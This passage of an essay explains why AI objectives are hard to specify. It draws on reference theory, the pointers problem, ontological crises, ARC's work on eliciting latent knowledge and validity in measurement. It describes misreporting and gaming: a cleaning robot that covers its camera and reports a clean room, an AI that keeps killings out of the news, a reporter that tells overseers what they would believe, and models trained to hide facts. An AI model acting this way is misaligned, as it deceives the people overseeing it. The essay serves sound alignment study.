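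The machine should be more cautious about acting on the wishes of our far-off future selves than about heeding their warnings. If those future selves would probably hugely value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the project to fail visibly and safely.

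This proposal still requires a description, but of a procedure for finding the objective rather than the objective itself, and that procedure could be wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone could apply the label "extrapolating Fred's volition" to a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and interprets its waving leaves. Fred would object, but a machine running that procedure would have no reason to agree with him. Yudkowsky also thought choosing the target was easier than designing a framework for a machine's goals that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

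The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a more modest pointer when he defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He means this *de dicto* (the AI aims at whatever the operator wants, under that description) rather than *de re* (the AI aims at the particular thing the operator wants). Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned in Christiano's sense because it is trying to get what the operator wants, although it fails the *de re* reading because it is not trying to get oranges. Learning about the oranges would give it a reason to change its shopping list, whereas a machine whose final goal was apples would have no such reason.

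The definition concerns motives, so an aligned machine can still make serious mistakes. Christiano considers "what the operator wants" even less clear than "trying". One difficulty is that a machine can change what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues from 2001, an AI learns that its goal is to satisfy its programmer and offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.

Kripke's work suggests a possible solution. We can use a description once to pick something out, then keep referring to that thing in situations where the description no longer fits it. For the cleaning robot, "what the owner wants" could mean whatever she comes to want, or it could pick out what she wants today, say a clean floor, and keep referring to that even if she later wants something else.

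| What happens | Does it give her what she comes to want? | Does it give her what she wants today? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans the floor | yes | yes |
| The robot drugs her until she prefers dirt, and leaves the floor dirty | yes | no |
| She takes up pottery and asks the robot to leave clay on the floor | yes | no |

Neither reading gives the answers most people would want, which are yes, no and yes. The fixed reading prevents the robot from manipulating her, but it also prevents her from changing her mind. To distinguish the drug case from the pottery case, a designer needs an account of which changes count as her own, which extrapolated volition attempts to provide.

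### What does a sample pick out?

A baptism still seems to need some description, because someone who points at a glass of water is also pointing at a liquid, a clear thing, a drink and the contents of a glass. To name water, they have to be thinking of the sample *as* a particular kind of thing. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin word for "as". A learner faces a similar difficulty when many rules fit the same examples, but the qua problem arises even for the person doing the naming.

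One solution is to add a general word, as in "this kind of liquid". That brings back a little description, though much less than a full definition of water, and the samples' shared chemistry mostly determines what else counts as water. Clean rooms, however, have no shared chemistry. A room may count as clean because people find it acceptable for its purpose, and what is acceptable in a garage differs from what is acceptable in an operating theater. If a designer shows a machine a hundred clean rooms, the rooms will also share the property of having been chosen by her, which is not what she was trying to convey.

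Putnam later argued more generally, in what is known as the *model-theoretic argument*, that too many assignments of words to things fit everything we say. Suppose a robot's whole theory consists of two true sentences, "The kitchen is clean" and "The hall is not clean." If we reinterpret its words so that "kitchen" refers to the hall, "hall" refers to the kitchen, and "clean" applies only to dirty rooms, both sentences are still true. Putnam did this on a larger scale. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, while the sentence keeps its ordinary truth value in every possible world. So even the intensions of whole sentences don't determine what their words refer to.

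Someone might object that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that "words refer to what causes their use" is just another sentence whose words we can reinterpret. David Lewis thought this reply missed the point, because if causes determine reference, they do so whatever anyone says about them. Lewis himself proposed that some properties are more *eligible* as referents because they mark real similarities in the world. The best interpretation fits what people say and do while also assigning eligible referents to their words. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because they are a far more eligible referent than Putnam's artificial mixture of cats and cherries.

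Eligibility gives a reason to interpret "water" as H<sub>2</sub>O, but it helps less with objectives that depend on human standards. A high number in a particular memory cell may well be simpler to define in physical terms than a clean room, let alone a good life. If so, preferring eligible referents could favor the proxy over the intended objective.

### Working out meaning from a brain

Putnam's puzzle becomes practical when a machine has to use facts about people's brains to work out what they want. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes a method that assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the machine looks for a decision procedure whose structure matches the brain's causal processes. It favors one that summarizes behavior compactly and interprets the person charitably,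 roughly by taking them to be as reasonable as the evidence allows. These criteria rule out absurd interpretations that fit the facts, as eligible referents do for Lewis.

The machine then assigns content to the person's thoughts. The simplest thoughts refer to the person's own sensations, and the rest are logical and causal combinations of these. A thought about water, for example, might be about the usual cause of certain sights and tastes. Ku's approach is *descriptivist*, meaning that descriptions determine what thoughts refer to. It can still handle Twin Earth, because "the cause of these sensations of mine" picks out H<sub>2</sub>O for a person on Earth and XYZ for their twin. Finally, the machine works out what each person's values would become by their own standards for making decisions.

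Ku wrote the proposal as a computer program, which makes it unusually precise. One early reader thought it was unworkable in practice but might serve as a model of the ideal. Another expected it to contain steps that nobody knew how to compute. Ku replied that the only uncomputable step was finding the shortest possible summary of the data, and that an approximation could replace this step, though the rest might take an astronomical amount of computation.

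Sensations have many causes, a difficulty that faster computers wouldn't solve. When someone sees a clean floor, the causes include the floor, the light it reflects, and the image in the eye. "The cause of this sensation" could refer to any of them, and if a machine chose the image, a convincing picture would meet its objective. Ku's method has to rely on the rest of the person's reasoning to select the floor. A related task is connecting a machine's goal to the right item in its model of the world, which researchers call the *pointers problem*.

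### What a representation is for

Causes alone also have trouble explaining mistakes. One speaker in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* observes that a brain can represent Santa Claus, although Santa has never caused anything. And if a thought meant whatever caused it, a person who mistook a fox for a cat would be thinking correctly about a fox. According to *teleosemantics*, a representation is about what it has the function of tracking. Things can fail at their functions, so the theory leaves room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that such theories are meant to show how mental states can be about things at all, usually in purely physical terms.

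Many versions of teleosemantics trace functions back to natural selection. The AI researcher Abram Demski uses a broader version, in which something means what it has been optimized to reflect accurately. A map is about a city, and not the other way round, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he considers lies as an obvious counterexample, since someone who lies that "the sun is green today" has not tried to make the sentence fit the sun. Demski answers that society works to keep words connected to what they refer to by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, society's effort outweighs his own, and the word still means wire.

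This gives a clear but unwelcome result for the cleaning robot. If its designer chose the camera to detect dirt, a report of no dirt from a covered camera is a mistake. But the robot's learned expectations of success seem to be about the camera reading and not the floor, because training adjusted them to match a reward that came from the reading. Philosophers have long had a similar argument about frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing. Some say that the frog's visual state represents flies because catching flies kept its ancestors alive, whereas the robot's success in training depended on the reading.

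Demski's title refers to the Swampman thought experiment, in which a perfectly formed man comes together by chance in a swamp. He has no history of optimization, so it seems his thoughts can't be about anything. Demski distinguishes *historical* optimization, which requires an actual process in the past, from *structural* optimization, which requires only that the thing be organized as if for a purpose. On the structural view, Swampman's thoughts have meaning, but apparently so does "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happen to spell it out. Demski regards this as a choice between definitions and draws no firm conclusion. A trained AI system does have a history, so the case matters less for engineers, who can often find out what the training rewarded.

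### Do a language model's words refer?

Many people now give AI systems objectives in plain English. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, which might raise doubts about whether its words refer to anything. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that they can, but that philosophers first had to remove a bias toward humans from their theories of reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may already be enough. If ants happened to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the marks would not refer to Peano. If a person named Luke texted the same sentence, his words would, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on that community's writing receives words with the same history.

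They leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community in the right way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who use words successfully without a clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would probably agree that he could learn to refer to Peano.

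Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are essential to meaning and that models lack them. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It turns out to be a baseball bat. Her listeners take her to mean the baseball bat, but most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They argue that a model has no such intention to settle what it means by "bat". They add that a shared history of use isn't enough, since Kripke himself required people who learn a name to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

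Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true when the word enters the network, but later layers adjust the numbers using the surrounding words, so the two kinds of bat can receive different representations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that any such numbers have many possible interpretations, but that is Putnam's puzzle, and it applies to brains as well. Their claim that a system trained to predict text could at most intend to predict text is harder to assess. Mandelkern and Linzen, by contrast, treat it as an open question whether a model can have the implicit intention that reference may require.

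For someone giving instructions, this dispute matters less than it might seem. When an owner tells a gardening robot to cut down the elm and spare the beech, the words are hers, and they refer to elms and beeches even if she can't tell the trees apart. A robot with a botanist's knowledge could follow the instruction better than she could. This is an advantage over a reward function she wrote herself, perhaps based on leaf size.

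The dispute does affect how she should understand what the machine writes back. Suppose the cleaning robot covers its camera and reports, "The room is clean." If its words refer, the report is about the room and is false. If they are meaningless, she can still ask how reliably such reports coincide with clean floors, as she would with a dial reading, but in both cases she has to check the floor.

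Even if a model's words refer, the model may misclassify things. Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. Similarly, a model's word "clean" could refer to cleanliness even though the model sorts rooms by what the camera shows. The word's history determines which rooms would satisfy the owner's request, but it doesn't directly influence which rooms the model has learned to recognize as clean or which outcomes it will pursue.

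## What if the objective concerns something the measurement cannot observe?

When a cloth covers the cleaning robot's camera, the owner can still look at the floor. Many objectives can't be checked this way. People want strangers to be happy and friends to be sincere, but nobody can observe happiness or sincerity directly. If an AI system learns from people's feedback on such objectives, they can at best give it an estimate.

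In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way in a country that gets little attention, and another doesn't. Unless the AI already knows that this difference matters, it has no reason to choose pictures that show it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally. If mass graves do appear, they will probably be in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

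### What the feedback contains

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model of the world that someone infers rather than observes directly. Even trees are latent variables in this sense, because our eyes receive only light. Let *Z* stand for the latent variables a person cares about, *u*(*Z*) for how much they value them, and *X* for what they see. They want *u*(*Z*) to be high, but the feedback they give is E[*u*(*Z*) | *X*], the value they expect given what they have seen.

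Suppose a world without the killings is worth 0 and a world with them is worth −100. After looking at pictures with no graves, the person thinks there is a 2% chance of killings they can't see, so they rate the world at −2. Stopping the killings reduces the world's value by 5, and keeping reporters out reduces it by 1. The person can see this loss but not which action caused it.

| Plan | Pictures | Killings | Person's estimate | Actual value |
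|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the killings | no graves | no | −2 − 5 = −7 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Keep reporters out | no graves | yes | −2 − 1 = −3 | −100 − 1 = −101 |
| Do nothing | graves | yes | −100 | −100 |

Maximizing *u*(*Z*) selects the first plan, while maximizing E[*u*(*Z*) | *X*] selects the second. This can happen even if the person reasons well. If 2% of worlds with clean pictures contain hidden killings, the person's estimates are right on average, since the mean of E[*u*(*Z*) | *X*] over everything the person might see is the mean of *u*(*Z*). But the estimates are no longer right on average when an AI chooses plans for the pictures they produce.

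Wentworth argues that having people rank an AI's descriptions of its plans would work only if they had accurate models of the world, unlimited time to think, and a clear idea of where each plan fits in those models. A premodern thinker asked to approve a plan involving genetic engineering would have had no concept of genetic engineering to judge it by. Watching what people do wouldn't reveal everything they value either, because they may care about strangers whom none of their choices affect.

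The latent variable may also correspond to nothing. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, but there may be no ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another system's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Theories of reference address this for words, but a machine can only use an answer it can compute. If it uses the person's model, it will repeat the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

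### Several problems under one name

Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five difficulties that people had been treating as one. He treats Goodhart's law as the background to all of them, because a rough pointer would be good enough if nobody optimized hard for what it picks out.

| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't examine a whole world, so even a perfect model of their judgments favors worlds that merely look good. |
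| Compressed pointer | Nobody can write out human values in full, so the machine needs a short specification that leads it to them. |
| Identifiability | Many combinations of values and errors explain the same behavior. |
| Ontology mismatch | The machine's model may contain nothing that matches what people care about. |
| Wireheading and manipulation | A machine that is unsure what people value may do well by making their values easier to satisfy. |

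The third problem is worse than it sounds, because the same choices can fit opposite preferences. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and choose as badly as possible. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation.

Wentworth was mainly describing the fourth. An *ontology* is the set of things a model contains. Demski's example is depression. We talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all the links between the symptoms but have no separate item for depression. It could then try to convince people that their depression is cured, which is clearly wrong, or use people's cruder model and treat them less well.

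Wentworth suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that the AI should then fail gracefully instead of using the best bad one. He wants the AI to rely on models that track what people care about, by people's own standards. For example, its estimate of depression should correlate with the true level as people conceive of it. It shouldn't aim to match people's own estimate, because it could do that by fooling them. People can sometimes trust another judge more than themselves, as a patient might trust a psychiatrist whose research has produced better treatments.

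This seems to describe the goal correctly. But the patient trusts the psychiatrist because of results that somebody could check, and a machine that is good at producing convincing results would earn the same trust. Demski answers that people can also inspect the machine's design for signs that it is trying to fool them, which requires knowing what to look for.

He also gives a version of the ghost example that is harder to dismiss. Suppose people believe they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy, and then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop both, or try to work out which values the belief had distorted. A machine could predict their reaction perfectly without predicting whether they would endorse it after careful thought. One commenter thought such cases were contrived,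 because most people's reasons for protecting their families don't depend on any single belief.

### When the machine's physics changes

A machine's ontology can also change after its designers have defined its goal. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the machine models the world as made of atoms. The designers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine adopts a better model, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model is labeled "carbon atom", so the old definition may give every future a value of zero.

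A chemist would tell the machine to look for nuclei with six protons. But about 99% of carbon nuclei also have six neutrons, so "six protons and six neutrons" would fit almost all the carbon the machine had observed. A machine that used this rule might discard the remaining 1% as impurities. The atomic definition can't show which rule the designers meant, because atoms in the old model had no parts.

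*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of event an *ontological crisis*. Its example is a machine that keeps a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then learns quantum physics. De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers called the task of finding the right match *ontology identification* and used diamond as their standard example.

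De Blanc rejected defining the goal by the machine's sensory inputs. This would avoid the crisis, since the inputs stay the same when the machine's model changes, but he considered any such signal only a proxy for what the builders want done in the world. He instead proposed a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities over several. If *U* is the original utility function, the value of a new state *s* is the average of *U* over the old states that φ assigns to *s*. He chose φ and a second function, which translates old states into new ones, so that each model could reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

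He tried this on a machine that models its corridor as having four positions and then finds that it has five. The machine can move left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The first two rows below give the best translation from ten runs of a search program. The other rows show how two goals translate, each originally worth 1 at a single position.

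| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position(s) | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| "Stand at the right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Stand in the third position" | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal is de Blanc's, and the translation preserves it as one would hope. The second goal could mean either "third from the left" or "next to the right end", which were the same place in the old corridor. In the new corridor they are positions 3 and 4, and the translation sends the machine to position 4 whichever one its designer had in mind. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

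### Asking the machine what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, instead explored whether people could extract the facts they care about from the machine's model, if it already contains them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan that looks best.

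Some plans look good because they put a screen in front of the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen or the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The training questions have to come from cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of these right. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's model that correspond to the diamond's location and reads off the answer. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that answer.

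| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | empty pedestal | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

Only the first two rows, where the reporters agree, can appear in training. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator will score better than the other reporter, because it copies the mistake. Friedl and colleagues apply their work on ambiguous training environments to this problem and prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

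### Why ARC found every proposal incomplete

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. The situation only has to be possible, so a rejected strategy might still work on real systems.

They began with better training data. One person could operate the vault and try to trick another, then supply the true answers. A reporter that simulates the fooled observer would lose points, but one that simulates a person who checks for every trick people can think of would not. AI assistants could teach people more tricks. But training a network may discover useful facts more easily than anyone can explain them, so the vault could still use a trick that nobody understands. People might instead adopt whichever model predicts the footage best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to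 "diamond", which would leave people in the same position as de Blanc's machine.

Since better data wasn't enough, they looked for penalties that would count against the human simulator even when both reporters gave the same answers.

| What to penalize | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of a person, the translator only some definitions. | If the predictor is large enough, translating it takes more definitions than modeling a person. |
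| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work. | The human reasoning needed for the training questions may be quick. |
| Reliance on late steps in the prediction | The theft comes before the footage of it. | It can be settled that people will be fooled before it is settled whether the thief will act. |
| Working with many predictors | The simulator needs only the footage, so it works with almost any predictor. | It can check for the original predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. |
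| Inconsistent answers | The simulator treats each case separately. | It can learn to keep its answers consistent. |

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit better proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving the counterexamples ARC had already published, but ARC then found new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

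The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be more useful for this than guesses about human opinion. But a reporter could encode information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and the second AI could learn the code. Another winner relied on continuity, because a human simulator's answer can flip when the world has hardly changed. This happens if a thief raises the screen a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. But it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" reverses the meaning while barely changing the predictor's internal state.

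Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved toward more basic mathematics. One paper concerned formalizing the "presumption of independence", which is roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. ARC described this formalization as an open problem central to its approach.

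### Experiments up to 2026

Researchers have since tested whether real language models hold knowledge that their answers don't reveal. Several successes come from models that researchers trained to keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user being female, but deny knowing it. The most effective technique for recovering the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue.

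Other researchers read answers from a model's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments with "quirky" models, in which probes recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. These results are evidence that models often contain knowledge their answers don't show, but they are weaker evidence about the vault, because researchers can count a success only if they know the right answer.

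In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no correct answers, or only answers to easy questions. They brought the tests closer to the hard case by adding complications that standard tests leave out. In some math problems, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In another test, the method had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on examples that were almost all harmless. No method did reliably well on any challenge, and combining methods helped only partly. When the prompt specified whether to sort political statements by truth or by political leaning, most methods did well on leaning and poorly on truth, because leaning stood out more in the model's internal activity.

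Researchers have also tested one of the ideas ARC had rejected during the contest, which was to label each piece of training feedback with the quality of the judge, then ask for answers suited to a better judge than any in the data. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward partly favored agreeing with the user, and a label indicated how strongly. They then gave the model a label meaning "not at all", which had never appeared in training.

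| Model | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three kept agreeing with users about as much as before. In a second experiment, on political articles, the same method raised even-handedness after training on slanted text from 49.8% to 64.8%, though the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training. ARC's objection was that a model trained this way might learn how the labeled judges behave and respond unpredictably to a label no real judge had. In six of the nine runs, the model responded as the researchers hoped. But anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the experiment with sums couldn't test whether the method reveals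 things people can't check.

### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the machine's model contained the same things as ours. Wentworth is fairly optimistic that it would contain some of them, such as trees. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you a good deal about the next. An alien or an AI with a very different model could find the pattern too, because it helps to predict things. Wentworth went on to develop a more general claim, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that a wide range of learners in the same world will converge on many of the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is true, a direct translator may need only a short dictionary, and the penalty on complexity has a good chance of working.

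The evidence so far is indirect. The successful probes suggest that language models have something like a concept of truth. Harris and colleagues also cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. It did this better when it was first trained on the subject without labels, as one would expect if training mostly points the model toward a concept it already has. But language models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up our concepts there. A better test would use systems trained without any text, such as a predictor trained only on video.

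Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of their thinking might be alien and have no short explanation. They worried less about a machine that reasons in atoms or strings than about a messy mismatch that nobody would recognize as a set of concepts. They also thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. Demski's examples give another reason for doubt. Trees may be a natural concept in Wentworth's sense, but people also want to be rid of depression, which may not be one.

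Even complete agreement about concepts would not decide between the two reporters, just as a preference for natural categories didn't decide between the coin and the end of the level. What people will believe is also a regular pattern in the world, and a machine that predicts human behavior needs a good model of it.

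## How do measurement researchers decide whether a measure captures its target?

Psychologists can't observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly, as the owner of a cleaning robot can observe the floor. They have tested for such attributes for more than a century, but they still disagree about what makes a test a measure of one attribute and not another. Designers face much the same question when they have to judge a proxy without direct access to the objective. Physicists faced it too, even for ordinary quantities such as length and temperature.

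### One concept for every instrument

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had previously reached. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones and decide what their readings meant. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he proposed that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it, a view now known as *operationalism*.

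We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman thought that these were, strictly speaking, two concepts of length and should have two names. He accepted using one name if the two methods give the same numbers wherever both apply, but only as a practical convenience.

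The view becomes awkward when applied to temperature. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so people in colder places use alcohol thermometers. On this view, the two thermometers measure different concepts, and an electrical one measures a third. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end, whereas scientists aim for a simple account that covers many phenomena. Bridgman doubted that nature was so simple. His caution has some merit, since two instruments that have agreed so far may later disagree, as the robot's camera and the engineer's inspections did.

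The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out a more serious problem. If the method of measurement defines the concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid. If "clean" means that the camera detects no dirt, a robot that covers the camera's lens has cleaned the room. Bridgman himself later admitted that equating meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context.

Some psychologists adopted operationalism anyway. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, defined hunger as the time since an animal's last meal. By this definition, two rats fed at noon are equally hungry later that day, even if one has spent the afternoon running on a wheel and probably needs food more. Later psychologists kept such definitions as provisional tools but stopped treating them as a word's whole meaning.

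### A place in a network of laws

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call an attribute such as proneness to anxiety a *construct* if psychologists postulate it and assume that test performance reflects it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users say it measures. They propose that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and, directly or indirectly, to things people can observe. They call this system of laws a *nomological network*.

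"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies in the example find correlations of 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' friends, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result shows that the test measures anxiety, but together the results fit what psychologists believe about anxiety better than they fit ambition.

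Physicists have to measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of the air in a room in different ways, but they treat both as temperature because one theory connects both procedures to a single quantity. A measure can also replace the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The readings then turned out to be more regular than touch, for instance in giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and we would now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree. A better measure could similarly replace a designer's first rough measure of an objective.

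Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative minimum for creativity's share. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%, and although this range is wide, it is more informative than simply calling the test valid.

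The method depends on people accepting the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Networks in psychology are also sparse, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that this leaves the constructs vague. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed their advice on testing these networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

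### What produces the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give a much shorter definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They say their account emphasizes "ontology, reference, and causality", while existing theory focuses on "epistemology, meaning, and correlation".

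The causal account separates a test's validity, which is a matter of ontology (what exists), from *validation*, which is a matter of epistemology (how we know about it). Validation is the collecting of evidence that a test is valid. A test can be valid before anyone has that evidence, just as a belief can be true before anyone can justify it.

The contrast between reference and meaning goes back to Frege. The network approach has the same problem as the older theory of names, which is that a description can fit something other than its intended target. Suppose a network specifies only that intelligence correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behavior. Many attributes fit that description, including a comfortable upbringing, just as Luke's description of Peano fitted Gödel. On the causal account, "intelligence" must refer to something real, but nobody needs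 a complete description of it, as with "water".

The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning might be perfectly correlated, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. A sound meter would then predict the brightness without error, but it would still measure only the sound. This contrast between correlation and causation is a little unfair to Cronbach and Meehl. They rejected the idea that a test is valid because it correlates with a chosen standard, and they asked which constructs account for differences in scores, which seems to be a question about causes.

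The causal account sensibly treats the cleaning robot's camera as a valid instrument while the lens is uncovered, because dirt on the floor then causes the camera to report dirt. A cloth over the lens breaks that connection, so the judgment that the camera is valid holds only for stated conditions. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2020) makes the same point about mercury thermometers, which don't respond to temperature once the mercury has frozen. Similarly, a questionnaire that works in France may fail in Chile, even if it is translated well.

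His main objection is that the definition doesn't specify how much of the variation in scores has to come from the attribute. If every change in intelligence had to change the score, and nothing else could, no intelligence test would be valid, because a test has a finite number of questions and people's moods affect their answers. But if it is enough that *some* changes in the attribute cause *some* changes in the score, the definition also accepts measures that the attribute affects only remotely. For example, if reading ability affects exam results, which affect income, which affects house size, then floor area would be a valid measure of reading ability.

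Larroulet Philippi argues that no fixed standard between these extremes works either, because different purposes need different properties. An education ministry comparing regional averages can tolerate far more random error in individual scores than a teacher choosing which children need extra help can.

The requirement that the attribute exist also affects objectives. If depression is only a set of linked symptoms, a questionnaire can measure the symptoms but not a single underlying condition, because there isn't one.

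### A reading test before and after coaching

Suppose a school authority assesses reading with a spoken quiz on grammar terms, with questions such as "What do we call a word that describes a noun?" Pupils learn a few more terms and become better readers with each year of schooling, but within a year group the better readers know no more terms than the others. The scores therefore correlate with reading ability only because both rise with years of schooling. If schooling accounts for 80% of the variation in each, the correlation is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8 across the whole school but 0 within a year group.

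The authority then publishes the scores, and teachers begin to drill the terms. Every pupil gains 20 points, and nobody reads any better.

| Account | Before the drilling | After the drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict operationalism | Valid by definition, since the ability is whatever the quiz measures | Valid by definition, and the pupils have improved |
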